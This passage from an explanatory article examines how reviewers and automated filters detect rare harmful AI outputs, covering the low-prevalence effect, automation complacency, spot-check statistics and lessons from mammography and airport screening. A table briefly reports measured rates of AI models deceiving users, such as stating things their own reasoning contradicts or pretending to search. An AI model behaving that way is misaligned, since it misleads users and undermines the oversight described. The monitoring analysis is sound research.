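In 35 cases, participants' own tests produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of these they did not recognise it, much as radiologists sometimes look at a tumour and dismiss it. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the fault, or they may have spent it repairing the code afterwards.

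Four of every six tasks began with faulty code, so rarity probably doesn't explain these misses. People resolved 28% of silent faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions performed. Practice could explain the improvement, but the improvement also fits Lyu's account, because when faults are common, feedback mostly reveals misses and gives people a reason to check harder.

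### Misses that come from trusting the system

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. They mentioned confidence in the AI, time pressure, low stakes and lack of interest. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Some users had decided to check less, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One user was reminded to check when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Twelve people's memories cannot show how common these lapses are, but they suggest a cause of misses other than rarity.

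Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less closely because it has usually worked. The low-prevalence effect can occur without such trust, since people also miss rare tools in pictures that no system has checked. The two are hard to separate in ordinary use because a reliable AI system rarely makes errors.

Mitchell and colleagues describe two related problems. With automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. With approval fatigue, users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Both can occur even when errors are common.

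*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) supports this for automation bias. It examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. Participants who saw the model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Showing them its top two answers improved their accuracy a lot when the model was right but hardly at all when it was wrong. People evidently follow AI even where its errors are common, though these participants may not have known how unreliable the model was on this set.

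The coding experiment suggests that trust can return quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after one that the checks had exposed. When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Complacency would explain the drop, but so would an expectation that faults had become less common. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

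An experiment could separate the effects of rarity and trust by varying each independently. Reviewers would look for the same planted errors, which would appear in 25% of the drafts for some groups and 2% for others. At each rate, half of the reviewers would see drafts labelled as written by an AI system, and half would see drafts labelled as written by a junior doctor. The researchers would tell all reviewers the true error rate in their drafts.

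If the miss rate rose by the same amount under both labels as errors became rarer, the rise could be explained without any special trust in AI. A larger rise under the AI label would suggest that complacency about AI adds to the effect. If reviewers missed more errors under the AI label, but by the same margin whether errors were common or rare, they would be deferring to AI regardless of its error rate.

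Reviewers may also become complacent about a reliable doctor, so a second comparison would help. Both conditions would have wrong doses in 2% of the drafts, but in one the AI would also make frequent, obvious spelling and layout mistakes. If trust is the problem, reviewers should catch more wrong doses in that condition. Flagging spelling mistakes often might also make reviewers readier to flag anything, so the researchers would need to track whether reviewers opened the patient's record to check the dose. More checking would suggest that they trusted the AI less, while more flags without more checking would suggest a change in their criterion for flagging.

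Such a study would have to be large. At a 2% error rate, 200 drafts contain only four errors, so 100 reviewers in each group, reading 200 drafts each, would have 400 chances to miss one. If reviewers missed about 30% of the rare errors and were all equally skilled, that would probably be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points between the two labels in how much the miss rate rises. Real reviewers differ in skill, so the study would need more of them.

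## How many outputs a spot check must cover

The physician in the clinic reads every draft, so a harmful one gets past her only if she fails to recognise it. A service that produces millions of outputs a day cannot have people read them all, so its reviewers can only spot-check a sample. They can miss a harmful output because it is not in the sample, or because they read it and pass it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide the problem the same way for OpenAI's automated audits, which must collect enough conversations and use a method sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

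Suppose reviewers pick outputs at random. Each one is harmful with probability p, the prevalence, and they recognise a harmful one with probability h, the hit rate. A single reading therefore produces a catch with probability ph. All n readings fail to produce one with probability (1 − ph)^n, so:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − ph)^n

Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its reviewers have a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Prevalence is then 0.001%, and ph, the prevalence multiplied by the hit rate, is 0.000007.

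| Outputs read in a day | Chance of catching at least one | Expected catches (of 100) | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.007 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| 428,000 | 95% | 3 | about 4,300 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 100% | 70 | about 100,000 |

The 428,000 figure comes from setting (1 − ph)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n, which gives roughly 3/(ph). The exact number for a single day is nearer 422,000, because reviewers never draw the same output twice. At one minute per output, reading 428,000 outputs would take about 890 people a full eight-hour day. They would raise more than 1,400 false alarms for every harmful output they caught.

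A spot check with a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful output can still miss most of them. About four of the 428,000 outputs reviewed would be harmful. Reviewers would catch three and pass one, and the other 96 harmful outputs would reach users unread. Better reviewers would help little, since even with a perfect hit rate they would have to read about 300,000 outputs for the same 95% chance.

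The service could also spread the work out by reading 1,000 outputs a day for 428 days, which gives the same 95% chance. That may be good enough for a minor fault that the developer can fix once somebody notices it, but about 43,000 harmful outputs would have gone out by then. The developer may also dismiss a single catch as a fluke. If it needs ten catches to recognise a pattern, reviewers would have to read about 2.2 million outputs for a 95% chance of getting them.

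### How rare harmful outputs are in practice

OpenAI has published rates that show whether one in 100,000 is realistic. Williams and colleagues used an automated grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5-series models. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4 and adds how many responses reviewers with a 70% hit rate would have to read for a 95% chance of catching at least one case.

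| Kind of misbehaviour | Cases per 100,000 responses | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true although the model's own reasoning indicates otherwise | 322 | about 1,300 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110 | about 3,900 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 35 | about 12,000 |
| Praise or help for extremist causes | 4.6 | about 93,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | about 116,000 |
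| The assumed example | 1 | about 428,000 |

The assumed prevalence is lower than any of these, but close to the earlier GPT-5.2's rate of extremist content, about 0.8 per 100,000. That estimate is based on about two cases in a sample of around 200,000 conversations. Reviewers who read a thousand outputs a day would probably catch a fabricated fact within a day or two, but they would need almost four months for a 95% chance of catching unsafe help with self-harm or suicide.

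These rates depend on the accuracy of the grader, which Williams and colleagues describe as validated but possibly imperfect. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 20,000, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 5 per 100,000, more than the measured rate for extremism. The sample also included only users who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with files attached.

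Some other published percentages are easy to mistake for rates of harmful output. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure describes people's conversations with ChatGPT, and most of the replies may have been fine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's error rates on difficult prompts, but says these rates do not represent average use.

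### What a clean result proves

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 outputs and find nothing harmful. If the true prevalence were p, this would happen with probability (1 − ph)^n, which falls to 5% when nph is about 3. That gives an upper bound:

95% upper bound on prevalence ≈ 3/(nh)

If reviewers catch 70% of the harmful outputs they read and find none in 1,000 readings, the upper bound on prevalence is 0.43%. At any higher prevalence, they would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one. In the assumed service, a prevalence of 0.43% would mean about 43,000 harmful outputs a day, while the true number is 100.

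A check of this size is also a poor way to detect a rise in harmful outputs. The reviewers would find nothing on 99.3% of days at the assumed prevalence, and on 93% of days if harmful outputs became ten times as common. Even if they became a hundred times as common, about half of all checks would find nothing.

Larger samples give tighter bounds on the true rate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations and note that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. This is the same rule with h set to 1, which assumes that their AI judge recognised every case. If the judge recognised 70% of cases, the true rate would have to be 0.0043% for the same chance of detection. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method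 at one case in 200,000 messages and adds that a million samples would probably not reveal a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. By the detection formula, even a perfect grader would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one in that sample.

The bound depends heavily on h, the reviewers' hit rate, so an organisation that doesn't know h cannot calculate the bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in the work of AI agents handling transactions. It concludes that the true prevalence cannot be inferred from such a judge flagging almost nothing. That is too strong if the hit rate is known, because at 20% a clean check of 1,000 outputs still gives an upper bound of 1.5% on prevalence.

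A spot check cannot show how rare a defect is if the judge or human reviewer cannot recognise it. A hit rate of 70% might mean that reviewers catch every wrong dose and miss every subtle reasoning error. The hit rate h for those reasoning errors would then be zero, and reading any number of outputs without finding one would put no upper limit on how common they are.

In practice, "no finds" means no confirmed finds, because 1,000 readings should produce about ten false alarms that somebody has to dismiss. If that person sometimes dismisses a real find, h in the formula must be the hit rate of the whole process, which is lower than the first reader's. The bound also applies only to the kind of traffic the reviewers sampled. OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests in a correction to the GPT-6 Astra card, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability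 across settings.

### Correcting a rate for reviewers' mistakes

A service may also want to estimate how common harmful outputs are, and the share that reviewers flag is a poor estimate. Rogan and Gladen pointed this out for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) and gave a correction. If f is the false alarm rate, the share of outputs that reviewers flag, q, is the sum of their hits and their false alarms:

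q = ph + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

The physician in the clinic flagged 1,080 of 10,000 drafts, or 10.8%, with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The formula gives 0.008/0.8, or 1%, which is the true prevalence.

It works so well here only because both error rates are known exactly. In practice, somebody has to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of items whose true status is known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both do this for AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. If the clinic had used a calibration set and estimated the physician's false alarm rate at 9%, the estimated prevalence would have been 2.2%, and at 11% it would have been −0.25%.

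At low prevalence nearly all flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts the false-alarm rate, f, from a flag rate that is almost the same size. A small error in f can be larger than the difference between them. The physician's hit rate matters much less. An estimate of 80% instead of 90% would have raised the estimated prevalence only from 1% to 1.1%. The calibration set should therefore consist mostly of harmless drafts, but the clinic would need about 140,000 of them to reduce the standard error due to uncertainty in f to 0.1 percentage points.

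Published corrections have had this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a catalogue of films, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The classifier wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, so any match rate below 3.2% would have given a negative corrected estimate, which the researchers replaced with zero. A zero produced this way does not show that there are no similar pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%.

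*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, h − f, is small. This happens when a reviewer can hardly tell harmful outputs from harmless ones. At low prevalence, a large denominator doesn't solve the problem. The physician's denominator is 0.8, and her estimate is still very sensitive to f.

The problem is much worse in the assumed service, where hits raise the flag rate only from 1% to about 1.0007%. If the service used a false alarm rate of 1% in its correction when the true rate was 1.01%, its prevalence estimate would be about 15 times too high.

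Rechecking every flag and counting only the confirmed finds avoids most of this trouble. If k is the number of confirmed finds, the estimate becomes:

p ≈ k / (nh)

Three confirmed finds in 428,000 readings, corrected for the hit rate h, give an estimate of 0.001%, which is the true value. With so few finds, the 95% interval is still wide, from about 20 to 290 harmful outputs a day. But an error in h now changes the estimate only in proportion. If the hit rate were 50% instead of the assumed 70%, harmful outputs would be 1.4 times as common as the service estimated.

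The person who rechecks the flags must be extremely accurate, because about 4,300 of them are false alarms. Wrongly confirming even one in a thousand of these would add about four false finds to the three real ones. A rechecker may be that accurate about wrong doses, because the correct dose can be looked up, but is unlikely to be on matters of judgment. Mental health clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

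### When the hit rate falls with prevalence

The calculations so far use the same h at every prevalence, but a hit rate measured on a balanced set may be too high for the live stream. For the breast radiologists, z(hit rate) was 0.65 lower in the clinic than in the laboratory. For the volunteers looking for tools, it fell by 0.95.

| Hit rate in the assumed service | Readings for a 95% chance of catching one | Upper bound after 1,000 clean readings |
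|---|---|---|
| 70%, as measured on the balanced set | about 428,000 | 0.43% |
| 45%, after a fall like the radiologists' | about 670,000 | 0.67% |
| 33%, after a fall like the volunteers' | about 890,000 | 0.89% |

Harmful outputs in the assumed service are about a thousand times rarer than the targets in those studies, so the true hit rate might be even lower. It might also be higher, because reviewers who get no feedback sometimes flag more when clear cases become rare.

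Strictly, calculating the upper bound requires the hit rate that reviewers would have if prevalence were at the bound, because the calculation depends on how often they would find nothing at that prevalence. Reviewers may catch a larger share of harmful outputs at a prevalence of 0.4% than at 0.001%, so using a hit rate measured at 0.001% could make the bound too cautious.

A changing hit rate also distorts trends. Suppose a new model reduces prevalence from 1% to 0.1%, and the hit rate falls from 70% to 50% as harmful outputs become rarer. Confirmed finds drop from 7 to 0.5 per 1,000 readings. A manager comparing those counts would conclude that prevalence had fallen fourteenfold, when it had fallen tenfold.

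The Rogan–Gladen correction can fail completely because the false alarm rate changes too. Suppose the clinic tests the physician on a balanced set and gets 90% hits and 10% false alarms. On the live stream, her criterion rises to 0.8, as in the earlier example, and she flags only about 2.5% of drafts. With the test's rates, the correction then gives a prevalence of −9%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists constant error rates among the assumptions of its own corrections. That assumption suits a human reviewer less well than the paper's classifier, because a run of harmless items makes a human more reluctant to flag. The rates should therefore come from the live stream, which in practice means planting known harmful outputs in it.

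### Reading where harm is more likely

Reviewers can sample where harmful outputs are more common instead of sampling all outputs at random. Suppose a tenth of the assumed service's outputs concern medicines, and these contain 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Prevalence among the medicine outputs is then eight times the average, so reviewers who sample only those need to read about 53,500 for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful output, with about 535 false alarms. An automated filter can concentrate the harmful outputs further, but it also makes mistakes.

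Reading only the outputs about medicines is the best way to catch individual cases, but it reveals nothing about the 20 harmful outputs elsewhere and can't give an overall rate unless the service knows how common harm is in the rest. A compromise is to read some of both groups and weight the results. If reviewers read 40,000 of the million outputs about medicines, each harmful output they find there represents 25, or about 36 after allowing for the 70% hit rate. If they read 10,000 of the other nine million, each one they find represents 900, or about 1,290 after the same allowance.

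With this split, the reviewers have about a 90% chance of catching at least one harmful output each day, compared with 30% for 50,000 random readings. But the estimated total, though right on average, is misleading on almost any particular day. On most days the reviewers find nothing outside medicine, and the estimate averages about 80 harmful outputs. About once in 64 days they find something there, and the estimate jumps by nearly 1,300.

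To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the reviewers should devote only about 40% of their readings to medicines. The standard rule for dividing a sample between groups gives this figure by accounting for both each group's size and how common the target is in it. Even then, they need half as many readings as a random sample would for the same precision, whereas to catch a case they need only an eighth as many. Estimating the assumed service's prevalence to within 20% takes about 100 confirmed cases, or 14 million random readings, which is more than the service produces in a day.

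Errors also matter differently for the two purposes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the AI judge got 24 verdicts wrong, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. Most of these errors cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. That might be acceptable in a monthly estimate of how often a model goes wrong. In the clinic, the errors don't cancel out, because a needless flag on one patient's draft doesn't help another patient who receives the wrong dose.

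## Using an automated filter to choose what people review

An automated filter can score every output for how harmful it looks and send only the highest-scoring ones to people. The service with 10 million outputs a day, 100 of them harmful, might use a filter that catches 90% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then receive about 10,090 outputs a day, 90 of them harmful. At one minute each, about 21 people could read them all in an eight-hour day.

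With a hit rate of 70%, the reviewers find 63 harmful outputs. They read another 27 but mistakenly approve them, and they never see the 10 that the filter missed. If they had read 10,090 randomly chosen outputs instead, they would have caught a harmful one on only about one day in 15.

The filter helps by raising the prevalence among the outputs that people read. Its two rates determine how much:

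odds of harm among flagged outputs = odds of harm among all outputs × (filter's hit rate / filter's false alarm rate)

Here the fraction is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so the odds go from 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 111. Prevalence among the flagged outputs is about 890 times higher than before filtering, but still only 0.9%. For half of the flagged outputs to be harmful, a filter with the same hit rate could wrongly flag only nine in every million harmless outputs.

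Reviewers are therefore still searching for rare targets. A prevalence of 0.9% is more than twice that of cancer in breast screening, but it is close to the 1% at which volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of the tools. Reviewers may well do better than they would on the unfiltered stream, but how much better is unknown because the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues included no prevalences below 1%.

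The filter also changes which harmless outputs people see, because it selects those that look harmful, such as a correct but unusual dose. Reviewers may find these harder to tell from harmful outputs. If they wrongly flag 1% of the harmless outputs in the queue, they raise 100 false alarms a day. At 10%, they raise 1,000, and somebody must separate those from the 63 harmful outputs that the reviewers correctly flagged.

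### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold sends people more outputs and leaves fewer harmful ones unread. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the reviewers' hit rate stays at 70% and that the filter's scores for harmful and harmless outputs follow two bell curves with equal spread. The filter's d′ is then about 4.4 at every threshold.

| Harmless outputs flagged | Outputs to read | Prevalence among them | Harmful outputs found | Read but passed | Never read |
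|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,100 | 0.1% | 69 | 29 | 2 |
| 0.1% | about 10,090 | 0.9% | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.01% | about 1,070 | 6.9% | 52 | 22 | 26 |
| 0.001% | about 150 | 35% | 38 | 16 | 46 |

The strictest threshold gives reviewers a short queue in which a third of the outputs are harmful, so they would probably miss a smaller share than the table assumes. But even perfect reviewers would find only 54 of the 100 harmful outputs, because the filter doesn't flag the other 46.

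If the threshold is relaxed from 0.1% to 1%, reviewers find six more harmful outputs but have to read ten times as much. That gain assumes they catch the same share of harmful outputs at a prevalence of 0.1% as at 0.9%. If their hit rate fell from 70% to 64%, they would find no more than before. A fall of that size is quite possible, since detection in the airport game dropped with every tenfold fall in frequency. Past some point, sending people more outputs could therefore reduce the number of harmful ones they find.

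The exact figures are not very reliable because they depend on the far tails of the two curves, where real scores may not follow a bell curve. A service would have to measure its filter's rates at each threshold it was considering.

### Checking the outputs that nobody reads

Counting the harmful outputs that reviewers find does not reveal how many the filter has missed. If a new kind of harmful output appeared and the filter scored it as harmless, reviewers would still find 63 a day. If the filter's hit rate fell by half, they would find about 32, and a manager might conclude that the model had become safer.

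Testing the filter on harmful outputs that people have already found may not reveal what it misses, because people may have overlooked the same outputs. Breast screening gives an idea of how much worse a filter can do on cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined software that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between two rounds of screening. The older version gave it to 87.1% and 45.0%, so the update improved results only on the cancers that radiologists were already finding. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening, so a lower score was not necessarily an error.

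A random sample of the unflagged outputs avoids this bias, but it has to be large. The ten harmful outputs are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, a rate of about one in a million. Reviewers with a 70% hit rate would have to read about 4.3 million outputs for a 95% chance of catching one.

A smaller audit can still reveal a serious failure of the filter. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged outputs a day and recognise 70% of the harmful ones they read. If a new kind of harm appeared 5,000 times a day and the filter missed all of it, they would have a 97% chance of catching at least one case on the first day. If they keep finding nothing, the upper bound on harmful outputs in the unflagged stream falls from about 4,300 a day after one day to about 140 a day after a month and about 12 a day after a year, as long as the filter and the traffic stay the same.

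The service can get more from the audit by reading more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold. Under the table's assumptions, eight of the ten missed outputs are among the 90,000 with the next highest scores, and about 48,000 readings from that group would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. Some of the audit must still cover the lowest-scoring outputs, because any kind of harm that the filter does not recognise at all would be among them.

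### Whether classifiers do worse when harm is rare

A classifier with fixed settings that scores each output separately gives the same output the same score whatever came before it. Its hit and false alarm rates, unlike a person's, therefore need not change when harm becomes rare, but the share of its flags that are correct still falls. With the same error rates, 99.9% of the example filter's flags would be correct on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, compared with 0.9% in the live stream.

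The same arithmetic applies to decisions people make with AI's help. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested radiologists who read mammograms after an AI system had given its verdict. They caught 85.2% of the cancers and wrongly recalled about 20% of the healthy women. The accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the cases had cancer, so roughly half of the recalls were correct. At a more realistic prevalence of 0.6%, the same rates would mean recalling 208 of every 1,000 women, only about five of whom would have cancer.

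Rarity can cause a more lasting problem when developers train the classifier. If almost all the training examples are harmless, a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible can succeed by flagging almost nothing, just as the physician's most accurate criterion missed about 70% of the harmful drafts. Developers can correct this by lowering the threshold, but that doesn't make up for a shortage of examples. A classifier trained on only three examples of a certain kind of harm may be unable to distinguish it from harmless text, and a lower threshold would then mostly add false alarms.

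To find out which of these has happened, a service can compare the filter's hit and false alarm rates on the live stream with those from its test set. If both are unchanged, the share of correct flags is low only because harmful outputs are rarer in the live stream than in the test set. If both have fallen, the criterion has probably risen, perhaps because somebody raised the threshold to shorten the queue. If only the hit rate has fallen, the filter's d′ is lower than it was in testing.

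Such differences between test and use are common. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI systems, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new setting. It concludes that each screening programme must validate the software locally. For a filter, small errors in estimating the false alarm rate matter most. A test on 1,000 harmless outputs could hardly distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, yet the higher rate would double the reviewers' queue.

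### What happens when reviewers see the filter's verdict

A service could also show people every output, or a sample of all outputs, and mark those the filter flags as suspicious. Radiologists have worked this way for years with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas of an image. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) tested how such marks affect the search for rare cancers. They pasted cancers into real mammograms and tested non-radiologists who had learned to recognise these cancers.

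In one experiment, 24 people searched 5,000 images, of which 2% contained a cancer. A red box surrounded the tumour in 60 of the 100 images with cancer, appeared elsewhere in 20 and was absent from 20. About a quarter of the images without cancer also had a box. Everyone looked for the same cancer throughout, but a later experiment made the task harder by using four different cancers and four benign masses. Other groups of 24 did similar searches without the boxes.

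| | One cancer to look for | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed with the box in the right place | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Cancers missed with the box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Cancers missed with no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers missed with the aid | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| Cancers missed by a group without the aid | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| False alarms with the aid | 2.2% | 35.9% |
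| False alarms without the aid | 0.2% | 13.1% |

In the easier task, people who had the aid missed two and a half times as many of the unmarked cancers as people who never had it. Kunar and colleagues call this over-reliance. It cancelled out the benefit of the correct boxes, so the aid did not reduce misses overall.

The result was different in the harder task, where people with the aid missed no more of the unmarked cancers than people without it, and half as many cancers overall. But they raised almost three times as many false alarms. The average rates imply that d′ was about 1.6 with the aid and 2.0 without it, and that the criterion was about −0.5 with the aid and 0.1 without it. The aid seems to have made people more willing to report a mass rather than better at recognising one, though differences between the groups themselves may explain some of the result.

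When the computer marks an image matters too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), 20 people searched images, 10% of which showed cancer. They missed 29% of the cancers when the computer's boxes appeared with the image, and 21% when they had to answer before seeing the boxes. False alarms did not differ reliably. The delay helped most when the box was in the wrong place. When it was in the right place, people missed more cancers with the delay (11%) than without it (6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

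People missed more cancers when the aid was optional. In another experiment in the same paper, they could ask for the boxes after their first answer, but did so on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, although they also raised fewer false alarms.

Telling reviewers that an item looks safe may be worse than telling them nothing. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people in four groups to look for cancer in images, with software that displayed written messages beside them. Some groups saw a message only when the software suspected cancer. The others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", and missed more cancers. The group that missed the fewest saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and no message on the rest. The messages were wrong about a third of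 the time, so a more accurate aid might give different results.

Reviewers should therefore not know which outputs the filter has passed. The service could mix the audit sample of unflagged outputs into the main queue without labels. However, adding 10,000 unflagged outputs to the 10,090 flagged ones would halve the prevalence of harmful outputs in the queue to about 0.45%.

Explaining the aid to its users has had mixed results. Patterson and Kunar cite an experiment in which people relied on an aid less after hearing that it could make mistakes. But the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes work by Kunar, Montana and Watson in which making an aid more transparent led to worse decisions.

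### Why aids have helped less in clinics than in tests

Older CAD systems did little to improve breast screening in practice. Patterson and Kunar cite a large study by Lehman and colleagues across many screening centres, in which radiologists performed no better with CAD than without it. Kunar points out that developers usually test these systems on image sets that contain many cancers.

According to the description of one of Wolfe's research grants on Grantome, a database of funded projects, AI tools for expert searchers have been less effective in use than theory predicts. Wolfe has proposed that low prevalence is part of the reason, and the grant description includes a plan to test this and try a remedy. No answer seems to have been published yet, so his proposal remains a hypothesis.

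In the 2017 experiment, 58% of the aid's boxes surrounded a cancer when half of the images contained one. At 2% prevalence only 5% did, although the aid's error rates were practically the same. A radiologist who finds that nearly every mark is a false alarm may start to dismiss the marks, including the few correct ones. Reviewers of a filtered queue could start to dismiss flags in the same way when 99 of every 100 flagged outputs turn out to be harmless. A graded score might help them decide which flags deserve more time, and Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reported in 2017 that such scores can be more effective than all-or-nothing marks.

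A poor aid can also make a good reader worse. In the study of radiologists who read after an AI system, the AI and the human first readers caught almost the same share of cancers (about 84%), but the AI raised far more false alarms. Radiologists reading second caught 85.2% of the cancers after the AI and 90.7% after a colleague.

### Randomised trials in breast screening

Newer AI systems have done better. In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the AI group, the software scored each examination. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

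The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an early analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance (P = 0.052). Recall rates were 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarizes the later results, which are clearer. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, with no significant rise in false alarms. Their reading workload was 44% lower. If workload means the number of readings, each woman's examination was read about 1.1 times on average instead of twice, so roughly one in eight went to a second radiologist.

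Extra detections alone do not prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers, because some of the additional tumours might never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better test, and they were 12% less common with AI support. That difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one country and one AI system. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, no other randomised trial has yet shown an increase in detection.

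MASAI also differs from the filter in the example because a radiologist still read every examination. A low score reduced the number of readers from two to one, so a radiologist could still find cancers that the software had underrated. The trial's results also do not show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much came from the decision support.

In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, so they could not over-rely on it in this first reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had passed it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

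The clinic could do something similar, since its physician already reads every draft. Of 10,000 drafts, she passes 10 harmful ones and 8,910 harmless ones. If a filter with the example's error rates then checked the drafts she had passed, and its errors were independent of hers, it would return about 18 drafts for a second look, half of them harmful. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however. If the filter detected only 45% of the harmful drafts she had missed, as the software did with interval cancers, it would return four or five of the ten, along with about nine harmless ones. About a third of the drafts on her short list would still be harmful, although she might be tempted to stand by her first decision.

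## Planting known harmful items to measure and improve detection

Every estimate of what a spot check or a filter achieves depends on the reviewers' hit rate, which ordinary work does not reveal. An organisation can measure it by planting known harmful items among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Many airports do this with Threat Image Projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports the threat, the software immediately displays a message that it was fictitious and records the result.

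Airports use these records to check on individual screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, many airports must retrain a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and the screener must pass a test before returning to work. The planted threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones, because they make threats less rare and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

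Planted items need a different design depending on whether they are meant to measure reviewers' hit rate or raise it. For measurement, they should be as hard to recognise as real harmful items and rare enough not to change how reviewers work. To improve detection, they must be frequent enough to affect reviewers' behaviour. If this works, the recorded hit rate will overestimate how well reviewers detect harmful items when none are planted.

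### How far to trust an airport's hit rate

At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the planted images, and the ratings imply that 34% of all planted images looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Images looked unrealistic more often when the threat was among loose items in a tray (65%) than when it was in a bag (8%).

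Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% is probably too high for real ones. Going by the ratings, this error is limited, because even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. But those other images may still be easier to spot than a carefully hidden bomb, and the screeners who rated them rarely see real bombs. The records are more dependable for comparing screeners, since those who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test.

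There is less evidence that threat image projection (TIP) improves the detection of real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that did not. Screeners also said that TIP made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt TIP may also differ from others in training or equipment, and the US performance data are secret.

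### Bursts of frequent targets

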